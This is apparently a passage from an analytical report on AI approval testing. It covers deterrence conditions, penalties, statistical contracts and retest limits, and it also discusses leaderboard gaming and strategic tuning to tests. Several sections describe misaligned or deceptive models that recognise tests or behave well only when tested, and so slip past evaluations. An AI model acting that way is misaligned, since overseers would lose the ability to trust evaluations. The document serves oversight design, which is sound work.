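If, for illustration, testing costs a developer $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the condition requires a to be at most 1%. If testing costs $2 million and approval is worth $10 billion, a can be at most 0.02%. Nobody could credibly certify the second figure with current tests. By the 3/n bound, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.02% of unacceptable models pass would take about 15,000 independently chosen unacceptable models, all of which failed. Even the 1% figure would take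 about 300. The two blind auditing exercises described earlier used six models between them, and some of those were honest. The test in the worked example passes 20% of unacceptable proposals, so it deters developers from submitting them only if testing costs at least a fifth of what approval is worth.

### Which costs and rewards count

Bates and colleagues apply the condition to three simplified versions of US drug approval, assuming the final trials cost $50 million. The last column of the table is that cost divided by the chance that a placebo passes.

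| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Average profit from testing a placebo if approval is worth $1bn / $10bn / $100bn | Largest reward at which the standard still deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49m / −$44m / +$13m | $80bn |
| One trial with a stricter result | 0.5% | −$45m / $0 / +$450m | $10bn |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.94% | −$1m / +$444m / +$4.9bn | about $1bn |

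The third version is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency came close to it when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. Bates and colleagues also use the table to criticize the decision analysis of Montazerhodjat and Lo, which took the supply of drugs as fixed. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that a 27.9% false-pass rate was best for pancreatic cancer. At that rate, if a trial costs $50 million, testing a placebo would be profitable on average once approval was worth more than about $180 million.

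The answer depends heavily on which costs C includes. Tetenov concluded that a false-pass rate of up to 15% would still deter companies with an average drug. Bates and colleagues get stricter figures because they assume unusually profitable drugs and cheap trials. They assume cheap trials because a company bluffing with a placebo would choose the smallest trial it could, which costs less and whose result depends more on chance. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) instead includes research and development, and puts the median fixed cost of a cancer drug at about $650 million. For a drug worth $10 billion, the highest false-pass rate that still deters is 0.5% using the cheap-trial cost and 6.5% using the $650 million cost.

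An AI overseer would face the same choice about whether to include training costs in C. A developer that hasn't trained a model can avoid those costs, so it considers them when deciding whether to start. Once the model exists, the money has been spent, and C is only the cost of testing and delay. An overseer that included training costs in C would therefore set too lax a standard for finished models.

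R is the value approval adds for the developer, which may differ from the model's sales. It is larger than sales if a release also attracts investors, and smaller if the developer can profit from using the model internally without approval.

### Penalties and fees

An overseer that can't make its test strict enough can try to change the other terms. Suppose that after a false approval the developer has to pay a penalty P with probability d, because someone discovers the danger and can prove it. A developer that knows its proposal is unacceptable then expects a(R − dP) from applying, and deterrence needs

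a(R − dP) ≤ C.

In the first illustrative case, where C is $10 million and R is $1 billion, a test that passes 20% of unacceptable proposals would be enough if dP, the expected penalty for a false approval, were at least $950 million. If half of false approvals led to a penalty, P would have to be at least $1.9 billion. In the second case, dP would have to be $9.8 billion even if the test passed only 1% of unacceptable proposals. P would then have to be $19.6 billion if half of false approvals again led to a penalty.

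When the test is weak, the expected penalty therefore has to be nearly as large as the reward, and legal liability has to be about as large to have the same effect. The penalty comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. A developer that controls most of the incident records can also lower d by keeping poor records.

The drug figures above leave out all such penalties, so they overstate real companies' incentive to gamble. Hossain and colleagues also point out that an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because doctors and later monitoring would expose it. This argument doesn't apply well to AI, because a dangerous model may still serve nearly all its customers very well.

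The overseer could also raise C by charging a fee. If acceptable proposals pass with probability b, a fee that brings C to between aR and bR deters unacceptable proposals and leaves acceptable ones profitable. With the worked example's pass rates of 20% and 95% and an R of $1 billion, C would have to be between $200 million and $950 million. Even a C of $200 million would exclude every developer whose model is worth less than about $210 million, however safe the model is. Setting the fee in proportion to R would avoid this, but the developer knows R better than the overseer does and has reason to understate it.

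### Developers that are unsure

So far the developer has known whether its proposal is acceptable. AI developers often don't know, for all the reasons that make their tests unreliable. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, work out what follows when the developer has only a probability. Let q be the developer's own probability that its proposal is unacceptable. It applies if

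[qa + (1 − q)b] R ≥ C,

which means that any developer that applies must have

q ≤ (bR − C) / ((b − a)R).

In the first illustrative case, suppose the overseer sets a at 0.5%, twice as strict as deterrence requires, and the test still passes 95% of acceptable proposals. The limit on q is then 99.5%. A developer that is 99% sure its model is unacceptable still applies, because the 1% chance that the model is acceptable is worth about $9.5 million and the chance of a false pass adds about $5 million. If every applicant's q were at the limit, about half of all approvals would be false.

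For applicants at the limit, the share of false approvals is roughly aR/C. To keep it below the one in 51 that the 98% bar allows, the overseer would have to set a at about a fiftieth of C/R, which is 0.02% in the first case and about four in a million in the second. Tetenov showed that C/R is the right cut-off in the worst case if developers know exactly what they have, but Shi and colleagues find that a stricter one is typically necessary if they don't.

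This worst case assumes a large stock of proposals that their own developers consider almost hopeless. Drug companies have such a stock in their abandoned compounds. The pool of AI proposals is probably better because leading models are few and expensive, although variants of one model are cheap to make. A developer may also be honestly mistaken. If it believes that a dangerous model has a 95% chance of being acceptable, no realistic test cost or penalty will stop it from applying, and the overseer can rely only on the test.

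A developer's attitude to risk also affects what it submits. Shi and colleagues calculate upper limits on the share of approvals that are false for drug companies with $5 billion of initial wealth and a $200 million trial, assuming that an ineffective drug earns at most $800 million. With a false-pass rate of 0.5% and effective drugs worth $50 billion, the limit is 56% if companies care only about average profit and 30.6% if they strongly dislike risk. For drugs worth $1 billion, it falls only from 2% to 1.87%. Dislike of risk therefore lowers the limit most when the potential reward is very large compared with the company's wealth. An AI overseer shouldn't rely on this effect, because a developer that expects the next model to decide the competition may prefer a gamble to staying behind. Even a C/R condition that holds exactly wouldn't deter a company that is willing to lose money on average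 for a small chance of winning.

### Good proposals that never arrive

If strictness had no downside, the overseer could set a very low a. Hossain and colleagues explain the downside with a model in which a company knows how effective its product is and chooses how large a trial to run, paying for each additional participant. A company whose product is worse than the existing one always picks the smallest trial allowed, while a company with a better product may pay for a larger trial because more data makes it more likely to pass.

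Under any standard, companies find it worthwhile to submit only products above some level of quality, and that level falls as the standard loosens. At one critical standard, that level is the line between acceptable and unacceptable products. A stricter standard has no benefit, because companies already submit no unacceptable products at the critical standard, and it deters companies whose products are only slightly better than the existing product. Under a looser standard, companies start submitting unacceptable products. The best standard is therefore never stricter than the critical one, however much worse the regulator considers a false approval than a false rejection.

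Hossain and colleagues use public data on costs and revenues and find that the customary 5% standard is close to the critical standard for drugs with typical revenues. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, they estimate that the critical standard is between 10% and 20%. They also warn that a 5% standard may keep effective drugs with low revenues off the market.

This result is compatible with the case for extra strictness when developers are unsure, because the two models make different assumptions about what the company knows. If the company knows its product's quality exactly, a test stricter than the critical standard only keeps out good products. Companies that are unsure still submit doubtful proposals at the critical standard, and a stricter test stops some of them. The assumption of uncertainty fits AI better, but the lost proposals still matter, particularly those from small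 developers, for whom the cost of the same test is a larger share of R.

The overseer won't find these losses in its records, which cover only the proposals it received. Hossain and colleagues find that when a regulator loosens its standard, the share of good applicants that fail can rise, because companies with barely good products now apply and often fail. A regulator watching only that share would think it was getting worse at recognizing good products, although it was approving more of them overall.

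*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) studies approval errors when firms choose what to submit to the regulator. Suppose two developers each have an unacceptable model for which approval is worth $1 billion, and the test passes 3% of such models. Testing costs the first developer $10 million and the second $50 million, so by applying the first gains $20 million on average and the second loses $20 million. Only the first has a financial reason to apply, so all the false approvals will come from that developer, although the test is equally accurate for both. Someone reading the record could easily conclude that the overseer favours that company. If a developer with a good model couldn't afford the test, the model would never be submitted, and the record wouldn't count it as a false rejection.

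In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), Armstrong and Vickers argue that it can be right for an overseer to forbid some good projects to encourage better proposals. Suppose a developer would rather publish a model's weights, which would bring the public a net benefit of 1, than offer the model only through its own servers, which would bring 4. If the overseer allows both, the developer publishes and the public gets 1. If the overseer forbids publication, a developer that can run the servers does so and the public gets 4, while a developer that can't run them submits nothing and the public gets 0. Forbidding publication is better on average if more than a quarter of developers can run the servers.

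The approval rule from the first section compares approval with nothing happening, which is the wrong comparison when a rejected developer would submit a better proposal instead. But the overseer usually can't see what else a developer could have submitted, and every developer has reason to say that it has no alternative. A ban meant to get developers to submit better proposals is easiest to defend where nearly all of them plainly have the better option, as large companies with their own servers do.

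### Letting the reward grow with the evidence

Under all these schemes, a developer that passes may earn everything the model can bring in, and one that fails earns nothing. Bates and colleagues instead propose a statistical contract, in which the amount the developer may earn depends on the evidence. The overseer offers a menu of licence functions, which are rules that turn test results into a maximum profit. The developer chooses one, pays C, runs the test and receives the licence that the function assigns to the result. The contract deters unacceptable proposals if no function on the menu gives them a licence worth more than C on average.

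Dividing the licence by C gives a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the proposal is unacceptable. Such a quantity is called an e-value, a measure of evidence that is rarely large by chance. A contract therefore deters unacceptable proposals if and only if it pays C multiplied by some e-value.

With the test from the worked example, the e-value could be 5 for a pass and 0 for a failure, since an unacceptable proposal passes 20% of the time and its average e-value is therefore 1. A developer that pays $10 million would then receive a licence to earn $50 million if it passes. On average, it gets back the $10 million it paid if its proposal is unacceptable and $47.5 million if it is acceptable. E-values from independent tests multiply, so a second pass raises the licence to $250 million and a third to $1.25 billion, provided the $10 million covers all three tests. If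 the second test instead misses many of the same problems as the first and passes 80% of the unacceptable proposals that got through, a second pass multiplies the licence by only 1.25, to $62.5 million.

Unlike a fee, the contract doesn't require the overseer to know R. A developer whose model could earn R maximizes its own profit by choosing a function that pays R when the evidence is strong enough and nothing otherwise. The resulting false-pass rate is C/R, which is the right standard. Bates and colleagues show that offering every e-value on the menu attracts the most good applicants of any contract that deters bad ones. The cap needn't cost those good applicants much, since e-values typically grow exponentially with the amount of data.

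As before, applying this to AI requires someone to know how often unacceptable models pass, which is difficult. If the overseer believes the rate is 20% but it is actually 40%, the contract pays the developer of an unacceptable proposal an average of $20 million for every $10 million the developer spends. The size of a licence may also be a poor guide to the danger. In the worked example, a proposal that has passed one test is still below the 98% bar, yet the contract would already let the developer earn $50 million. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, serving $50 million worth of customers may be enough to cause most of the harm. An overseer could avoid this by applying the bar first and letting the licence grow only after the proposal clears it.

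Developers also watch results as they come in and can stop testing when they look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, October 2026) extends the contract to this case, requiring that no unacceptable proposal be profitable on average, whatever stopping rule the developer uses. If the overseer pays only at the end, the contracts that meet this requirement are those that pay C multiplied by an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is a valid e-value whenever the developer stops.

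An overseer may prefer to grant the reward in instalments that it can't take back. With this kind of evidence, the chance that an unacceptable proposal ever reaches level k is at most 1/k, so a payment of r at that level costs at most r/k on average for such a proposal. The overseer can choose any set of milestones in advance as long as these costs add up to no more than C. If C is $10 million, it could license $30 million of earnings when the evidence reaches 10 and another $700 million when it reaches 100, which use $3 million and $7 million of C. Chugg and colleagues charge the developer only when it enters, whereas the sequential contract of Bates and colleagues can charge for each round but fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance.

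### An auction for approval

Statistical contracts stop bad proposals from being profitable, but they don't reward a developer for making an acceptable model safer. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a mechanism that would. The regulator sets a minimum compliance score, and each developer decides how much to spend on raising its model's score. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and clears the others for release. It then pairs the cleared models at random and gives the higher scorer in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster deployment. Economists call this an all-pay auction because every bidder pays whether or not it wins.

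Under a plain pass mark, a developer spends just enough to reach the minimum. With the premium, it spends more, and the extra amount is

vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where v is what the premium is worth to the developer and F(v) is the share of participants that value it less. Bornstein and colleagues scale all money to run from 0 to 1. If premium values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a developer that values the premium at 0.4 outspends 80% of the others. It expects to win 0.32 and spends an extra 0.16.

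In simulations by Bornstein and colleagues, developers spend up to 20% more on compliance under the auction than under a plain pass mark, and participation is up to 15% higher. These figures come from formulas applied to invented distributions of developers' gains, and no companies or test subjects took part. The comparison also favors the auction, because the regulator pays a premium under the auction but nothing under the pass mark. Some of the rise in participation comes from this extra money, and a fairer comparison would give the pass mark the same budget.

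The mechanism also requires the regulator to measure compliance as a single number that rises whenever the developer spends more. Bornstein and colleagues check this with image classifiers that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They raised the share of training images showing the minority racial group from 5% to 50%, and a standard measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Spending more on data therefore improved fairness, on a measure that was agreed in advance and easy to compute. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model would help with a biological weapon or behave differently outside a test. Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which averages experts' grades in several areas, as an example of how a regulator could score whole models. In such an average, a good grade on privacy can offset a bad grade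 on catastrophic risk.

In the auction model, a developer's spending determines its score, and the score is the AI model's true compliance, so an unacceptable model never passes. If the test makes mistakes, an unacceptable model that scores well by luck or preparation can win both approval and the premium, so the premium becomes part of R. At the largest premium Bornstein and colleagues consider, which is worth as much to the developer as deployment, this could halve the false-pass rate that the overseer can tolerate.

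## Repeated attempts and selective reporting

The calculations so far were for a single test of each proposal. In practice, a developer whose model fails can often try again, and the overseer may see only the attempt that succeeded. The value of that pass as evidence depends on what the developer did after the failures.

### Replacing, retesting or altering a failed model

Alignment researchers have debated a scenario in which a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developer intended, but only 10% of the models it trains from the list are aligned. The developer's test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. So 9% of all models are aligned and pass, another 9% are misaligned and pass, and a model that passes at its first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned.

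| What the developer does after a failure | Chance that the model that finally passes is aligned | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Discards the model and trains a fresh one | 50% | Each new model comes from the same list, and earlier failures don't influence its training |
| Retests the same model, up to ten times | about 15% | The test's errors are independent from one run to the next |
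| Alters the model until it passes | 10% | The alterations change the test result and leave the aims as they were |

A developer that discards every model that fails needs 5.6 models on average to find one that passes, because only 18% of candidates pass. But the evidence stays as good as it was, since each model is tested only once.

Retesting gives a misaligned model more chances to pass. In ten runs, an aligned model is almost certain to pass at least once, and a misaligned one does so with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Out of 1,000 models, 100 aligned and 586 misaligned ones get through. Independent errors hurt the overseer here because a model needs only one pass, whereas they helped in the worked example, where it had to pass both tests. If the test always gave the same model the same result, half of the models that passed would be misaligned, however many times they were retested.

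The 10% for altering a model rests on the pessimistic assumption that every misaligned model that fails has a close relative that is just as misaligned and passes. Every model then passes in the end, so the overseer learns nothing from the test. But some alterations may make the model aligned. Of 100 candidates, 81 are misaligned and fail. If alteration made about half of these aligned, this method would match the 50% from discarding, with one training run instead of 5.6.

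Even the 50% depends on knowing the base rate. Suppose nobody knows whether alignment is easy or hard, and it is equally likely that 19% or 1% of the models from the list are aligned. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt is still 50% likely to be aligned. But a model that passes after ten others have failed is only 25% likely to be aligned, because ten failures suggest that the ideas are bad. If the developer keeps going until a model passes and doesn't reveal how many it discarded, the overseer should think the model is 38% likely to be aligned. A developer can therefore mislead the overseer just by leaving out the number of attempts.

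Discarding models that fail doesn't make up for a weak test either. If 1% of candidates are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### Tests that guide training

In practice, developers mix these methods. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, released in 2025, described running the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training. One critic objected that the results had guided the training, and that Anthropic seemed to continue until enough of the evaluations looked good. Any model released that way will pass, even if it is deceptive and recognised the tests, or has learned to behave well only in the cases tested.

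People who had worked on the assessment disputed this description. They said they had not trained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests, and that they gave more weight to other evaluations when one had influenced training. They said they had also examined early snapshots, in which a deceptive model would probably have slipped up. But they had not reserved any evaluation for the end. One of them conceded that varying the tests only postpones the problem, because developers can also keep adjusting a model until their best human attackers find nothing. He also said that the case for releasing the model rested on its limited abilities, not on the alignment tests.

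Another reply is that developers are sometimes right to train on a test. Doing so usually brings the pass rates of aligned and misaligned models closer together, which makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment, but it may also raise the share of tested models that are aligned. Which effect is larger depends on the test. If a test can steer a model toward good aims early in training, while the model is too weak to fake them, using it then may do more good than using it at the end.

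Suppose the developer in the scenario has two tests with independent errors, each right 90% of the time. If it keeps both out of training and discards every model that fails either, the model it keeps is 90% likely to be aligned, but it has to train 11 models on average. Suppose instead that it trains on one test, which raises the share of aligned models to 25% but makes that test worthless as evidence. A model that passes the other test is then 75% likely to be aligned, and the developer has to train only 3.3 models on average. Few developers could afford to train and discard ten leading models, so the cheaper method may be the realistic one. The 25% is invented, though, and a developer that wants approval has an incentive to assume a high figure. An overseer could ask which tests influenced training, give passes on those almost no weight, and rely on the rest.

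### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each AI model. The scores measure people's preferences rather than safety, but the site provides unusually good evidence of how developers behave when they can choose which results to publish.

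*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted ten private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

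To see what a developer could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, which employs several of them and competes on the leaderboard. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

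LMArena, which runs the site, rejects much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The better of two identical copies would then beat its true score by about 6 points on average, and the best of 27 by about 20. LMArena's estimate is lower, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena has a stronger objection to a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found much larger gains, because the result depends on how widely they assumed the scores would vary. It also argues that benchmarks are meant to help developers find their best version, which is a fair explanation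 of the 38-point gap to the extent that the gap reflects a real difference between versions.

LMArena's main defence is that the bias fades as people keep voting after a model is released. This works for a leaderboard that stays open, but an approval test normally ends with the decision, so a score inflated by luck goes uncorrected unless the overseer tests the model again.

A developer also learns about the test from each private variant it enters. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of visitors' prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model on data from the site, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to real visitors. Even so, a developer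 that makes many attempts can learn the style of a test as well as benefit from luck.

Llama 4 shows another form of selection, in which different versions of a model take different tests. Meta tested a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena that it had customised to please human voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, notes that he had had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known the details first-hand.

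This matters a great deal when an overseer relies on several tests together. Suppose a developer has ten unacceptable variants, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing each of three tests. The chance that at least one variant passes all three tests is 7.7%, but the chance that every test is passed by at least one variant is 71%. An overseer that doesn't check that all the results belong to the same version could mistake passes by different variants for a single variant passing every test. The leaderboard, now called Arena, addresses this risk in its April 2026 policy, which requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ.

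### Missing failures in clinical trials

A high share of successes doesn't prove that a developer has hidden its failures. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2019) examined 12,621 results from 4,977 drug trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register. Drug companies usually run a fairly small phase II trial before the larger phase III trial on which the FDA mainly bases its decision. In company-sponsored trials, 45.7% of phase II results and 70.6% of phase III results were statistically significant. For universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside industry, the share was about 35% in both phases.

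The jump could mean that companies conceal bad phase III results, or that they stop developing drugs that do poorly in phase II, which saves money and spares volunteers a pointless trial. Adda and colleagues separated the two explanations by matching phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result, then gave more weight to the phase II results that made continuing more likely. This gave the share of significant results to expect in phase III if companies dropped weak drugs but concealed no results.

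For the ten largest companies, dropping weak drugs explained about 85% of the difference, and the remainder was not statistically significant. For smaller companies, it explained only 29%, leaving 18.4 percentage points unexplained. The number of phase III results from smaller companies also jumped at the threshold for significance and remained high beyond it, as one would expect if some results that fell short had not been reported. There was no spike just above the threshold, so companies were probably not adjusting near misses to make them significant. The less important outcomes of the same trials showed no such jump.

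Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. Their estimate assumes that a drug would on average get the same result in phase III as in a similar phase II trial, so the part of the phase III excess that selection doesn't explain is a reason for suspicion, not a measure of fraud. The comparison between large and small companies is the useful part for an AI overseer. Both groups report far more successes in phase III than in phase II, but the large companies' excess comes mostly from discarding weak candidates, which is harmless. The jump at the threshold in the smaller companies' phase III results was a warning sign, but estimating how much of each group's excess had a harmless explanation required linking phase III results to phase II.

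### Registers, limits and stricter retests

ClinicalTrials.gov made that comparison possible because sponsors report failed trials as well as successful ones. In the alignment scenario, retesting helps an overseer that sees every run but misleads one that sees only the best. If a model fails twice and then passes, an overseer that sees only the last run would give it a 50% chance of being aligned. Given all three results and independent errors, the chance is 1.2%. If the model passes all three times, the chance is 98.8%.

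A register of AI tests would require developers to record each test and the model version before they know the result, and to report the outcome whatever it is. Singh and colleagues want a similar rule for the leaderboard, under which every score, including those of private variants, would be published permanently and developers could not withdraw any. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* still allows developers to test several variants and see the results privately. It labels a released model's score preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

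Adda and colleagues warn that mandatory registration can reduce companies' incentive to run trials at all, and they want this effect measured before governments tighten the rules. An AI developer might likewise avoid looking for a danger if finding it would create a permanent record. Developers also run evaluations constantly during training, and a register that listed each one would make the important entries hard to find. An overseer could ask developers to register in advance only the tests they may want to cite, and to report how many others they ran. A developer could still run an unregistered test on its own computers and register it only after learning that the model will pass. Registers also contain errors. Colgate-Palmolive had entered a value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results in the drug register, apparently by mistake, and Adda and colleagues had to exclude the company.

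A limit on attempts is easier to enforce when the overseer runs the test. In the scenario, cutting the number of attempts from ten to three raises the chance that a passing model is aligned from 15% to 29%, and only one aligned model in 1,000 fails all three. Allowing only one attempt raises that chance to 50% but rejects one aligned model in ten. It is hard to decide what counts as another attempt, because a developer can change a model slightly and call it new, or submit through a subsidiary. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each developer perhaps three private variants at a time, so that the limit applies to the company rather than the model.

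The cost of each attempt also affects deterrence. If a developer pays the whole cost of testing every time, repeated attempts don't make an unacceptable proposal more profitable, because each attempt loses money on average. Cheaper retests can make repeated attempts profitable. In the earlier case, a $10 million test with a 1% false-pass rate was just strict enough to deter a developer seeking an approval worth $1 billion. If the $10 million buys ten independent runs instead of one, an unacceptable model passes at least one of them with probability 9.6%, and the developer expects to gain about $86 million.

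An overseer can keep the total risk constant by making each run stricter. To hold an unacceptable model's overall chance of passing at 1% across ten runs, it would set the false-pass rate for each run at about 0.1%. If it doesn't want to fix the number of runs in advance, it can allow 0.5% for the first, 0.25% for the second, and keep halving, since these rates never add up to more than 1%. Statisticians face the same problem when researchers analyse their data repeatedly as it comes in. *New frontiers in the p-hacking practices* explains that a researcher who tests after every new observation and never stops collecting is certain to find a significant result eventually. The e-processes of Chugg and colleagues avoid this because they remain valid whenever the developer stops, but only if every result is included.

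Stricter retests most burden a developer that has honestly fixed its model, because it now faces a tougher test than a competitor that got it right the first time. They also require false-pass rates well below 1%, which are even harder to certify than a rate of 1%.

A simpler measure borrows from LMArena's preliminary scores. The developer may test as often as it likes, but the overseer then runs one new test on the submitted model, which the developer can't repeat. If a model passed after up to ten retests, passing the new test would raise its chance of being aligned from 15% to 61%. This removes the benefit of luck without requiring a complete record of earlier tests. It offers much less protection if the developer has altered its model to suit this kind of test, and secret or randomised questions only partly solve that problem.

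### Telling the developer less

Repeated attempts are also dangerous because the developer learns from the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this in machine learning competitions, where participants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows how often they are wrong. They describe an attack that needs no skill. When each label is either 0 or 1, a participant submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that are right slightly more than half the time, and combines them by majority vote on each label. The vote adds up the small advantages over chance that the kept lists have on the hidden labels.

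In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 labels determined the public score. Under ordinary scoring, the participant's combined list appeared to improve steadily with more submissions, but its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at 50% because the participant had learned only the quirks of the public sample. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt show that this rounding is far too fine to stop the attack.

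Their alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly improves on the participant's best so far. The organiser first chooses a step size η (eta), and then treats each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. It compares this with the last error rate it reported to that participant.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than η, it rounds the rate to the nearest multiple of η, reports it and makes it the new best.
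4. Otherwise it reports the old best again.

Suppose η is one percentage point and the best reported error rate is 20%. A submission with an error rate of 19.4% gets the answer "20%", as would one with 35%. A submission with 18.7% gets "19%", and a later submission must then fall below 18% to change the answer.

The method works because the reported score can fall only about 1/η times, or 100 times in this example. At every other submission, the participant gets an answer it already had. It can no longer tell which random lists were slightly lucky, so the attack has little to combine. With n hidden labels and k submissions, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the reported best score is, with high probability, at most of the order of

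(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Under ordinary scoring, the attack can produce an error of the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies that error by ten. With 4,000 labels, the same increase raises the Ladder's limit on error by only about 11%. But the Ladder needs a lot of data to be precise, since halving the limit takes roughly eight times as many labels.

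Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It takes the difference between the new submission and the previous best on each label, and reports the new score only if the average improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of those differences. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, apart from a few statistically insignificant swaps in the top ten. Participants in that contest had not overfitted much, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. The evidence that it stops dishonest ones comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

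The guarantee covers each participant separately, but a participant with many accounts gets a ladder for each one. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI overseer would have the same problem if a developer sought approval through subsidiaries and partner companies.

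An overseer could use the same idea by telling a developer only whether a new version is clearly safer than its last one. Withholding details does little harm in a competition beyond frustrating the participants, but in safety testing a failure may reveal a danger that the developer needs to understand to fix, perhaps in a model its staff already use. One compromise is to split the test in two. The overseer gives the developer full details of failures on one part and bases its decision on the other, about which it reveals almost nothing. This takes twice as much test material, and it works only while the two parts are different enough that fixing failures on the first doesn't amount to rehearsing for the second.

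## Changing the model or the submission to suit the test

After a model fails a test, its developer can make it safer or tune it to the test. Tuning raises the score without making the model correspondingly safer. A developer can do this deliberately, for example by training on material that resembles the test, or unintentionally, by keeping whichever version scores best.

### When tuning is the cheaper option

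A developer that cares only about approval will pick whichever route costs less. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, describe this choice for a loan applicant just below the lender's pass mark. The applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their reported income at 0.3 or overstate their assets at 0.2. The loan is worth 1 to them. If the lender catches them faking, they lose the loan and pay a penalty of 1.

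If the lender checks 5% of claims, the risk adds 0.1 to the price of each fake, and the applicant overstates their assets for a total of 0.3. If it checks 40%, the risk adds 0.8 and the credential becomes the cheapest route. Faking stops once

chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ cost of real improvement − cost of faking.

For the asset report, the right-hand side is 0.4, so checking 20% of reports is enough. If the credential cost more than the loan is worth, however, the applicant's alternative to faking would be to give up, and the lender would have to check 40%. AI overseers may often be in this position, because for some dangers nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably safe, however much they spend. Developers are then most tempted to tune to the test when they can't solve the underlying problem.

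Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best rate of checking is the lowest one that deters faking, because checks sometimes accuse honest applicants. The lender can get the same deterrence from frequent checks with mild penalties or rare checks with severe ones. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties, but the public is better off with frequent checks and milder penalties. False accusations would be a real risk in AI testing too, since tuning a model to a test is hard to tell from ordinary training, so frequent checks look like the better choice there as well.

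### Raising the pass mark

Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a game in which a decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and each applicant then changes its features if acceptance is worth more to it than the money and effort the change takes. The decision-maker wants to classify applicants correctly by their original features. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better and starts to use the number of books in admissions, so parents buy books that nobody reads.

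An overseer can respond by raising the pass mark. Suppose a model is acceptable if its true safety score is at least 60, each point that tuning adds to the measured score costs $10 million, and approval is worth $200 million. A developer will then pay for tuning if it needs less than 20 more points to pass.

| True score of the model | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 80 | Pass mark of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
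| 45 (unacceptable) | Tunes and passes | Fails | Fails |
| 55 (unacceptable) | Tunes and passes | Fails | Fails |
| 65 (acceptable) | Passes | Tunes and passes | Fails |
| 75 (acceptable) | Passes | Tunes and passes | Tunes and passes |
| 85 (acceptable) | Passes | Passes | Tunes and passes |

With a pass mark of 80, the overseer makes the right decision on every model. The developers of the two unacceptable models no longer tune them, but the developers of two acceptable models now do, spending $200 million in total to make them look safer. If either of these developers refuses to tune, the overseer rejects an acceptable model. With a pass mark of 90, the overseer rejects the model with a true score of 65 whatever its developer does.

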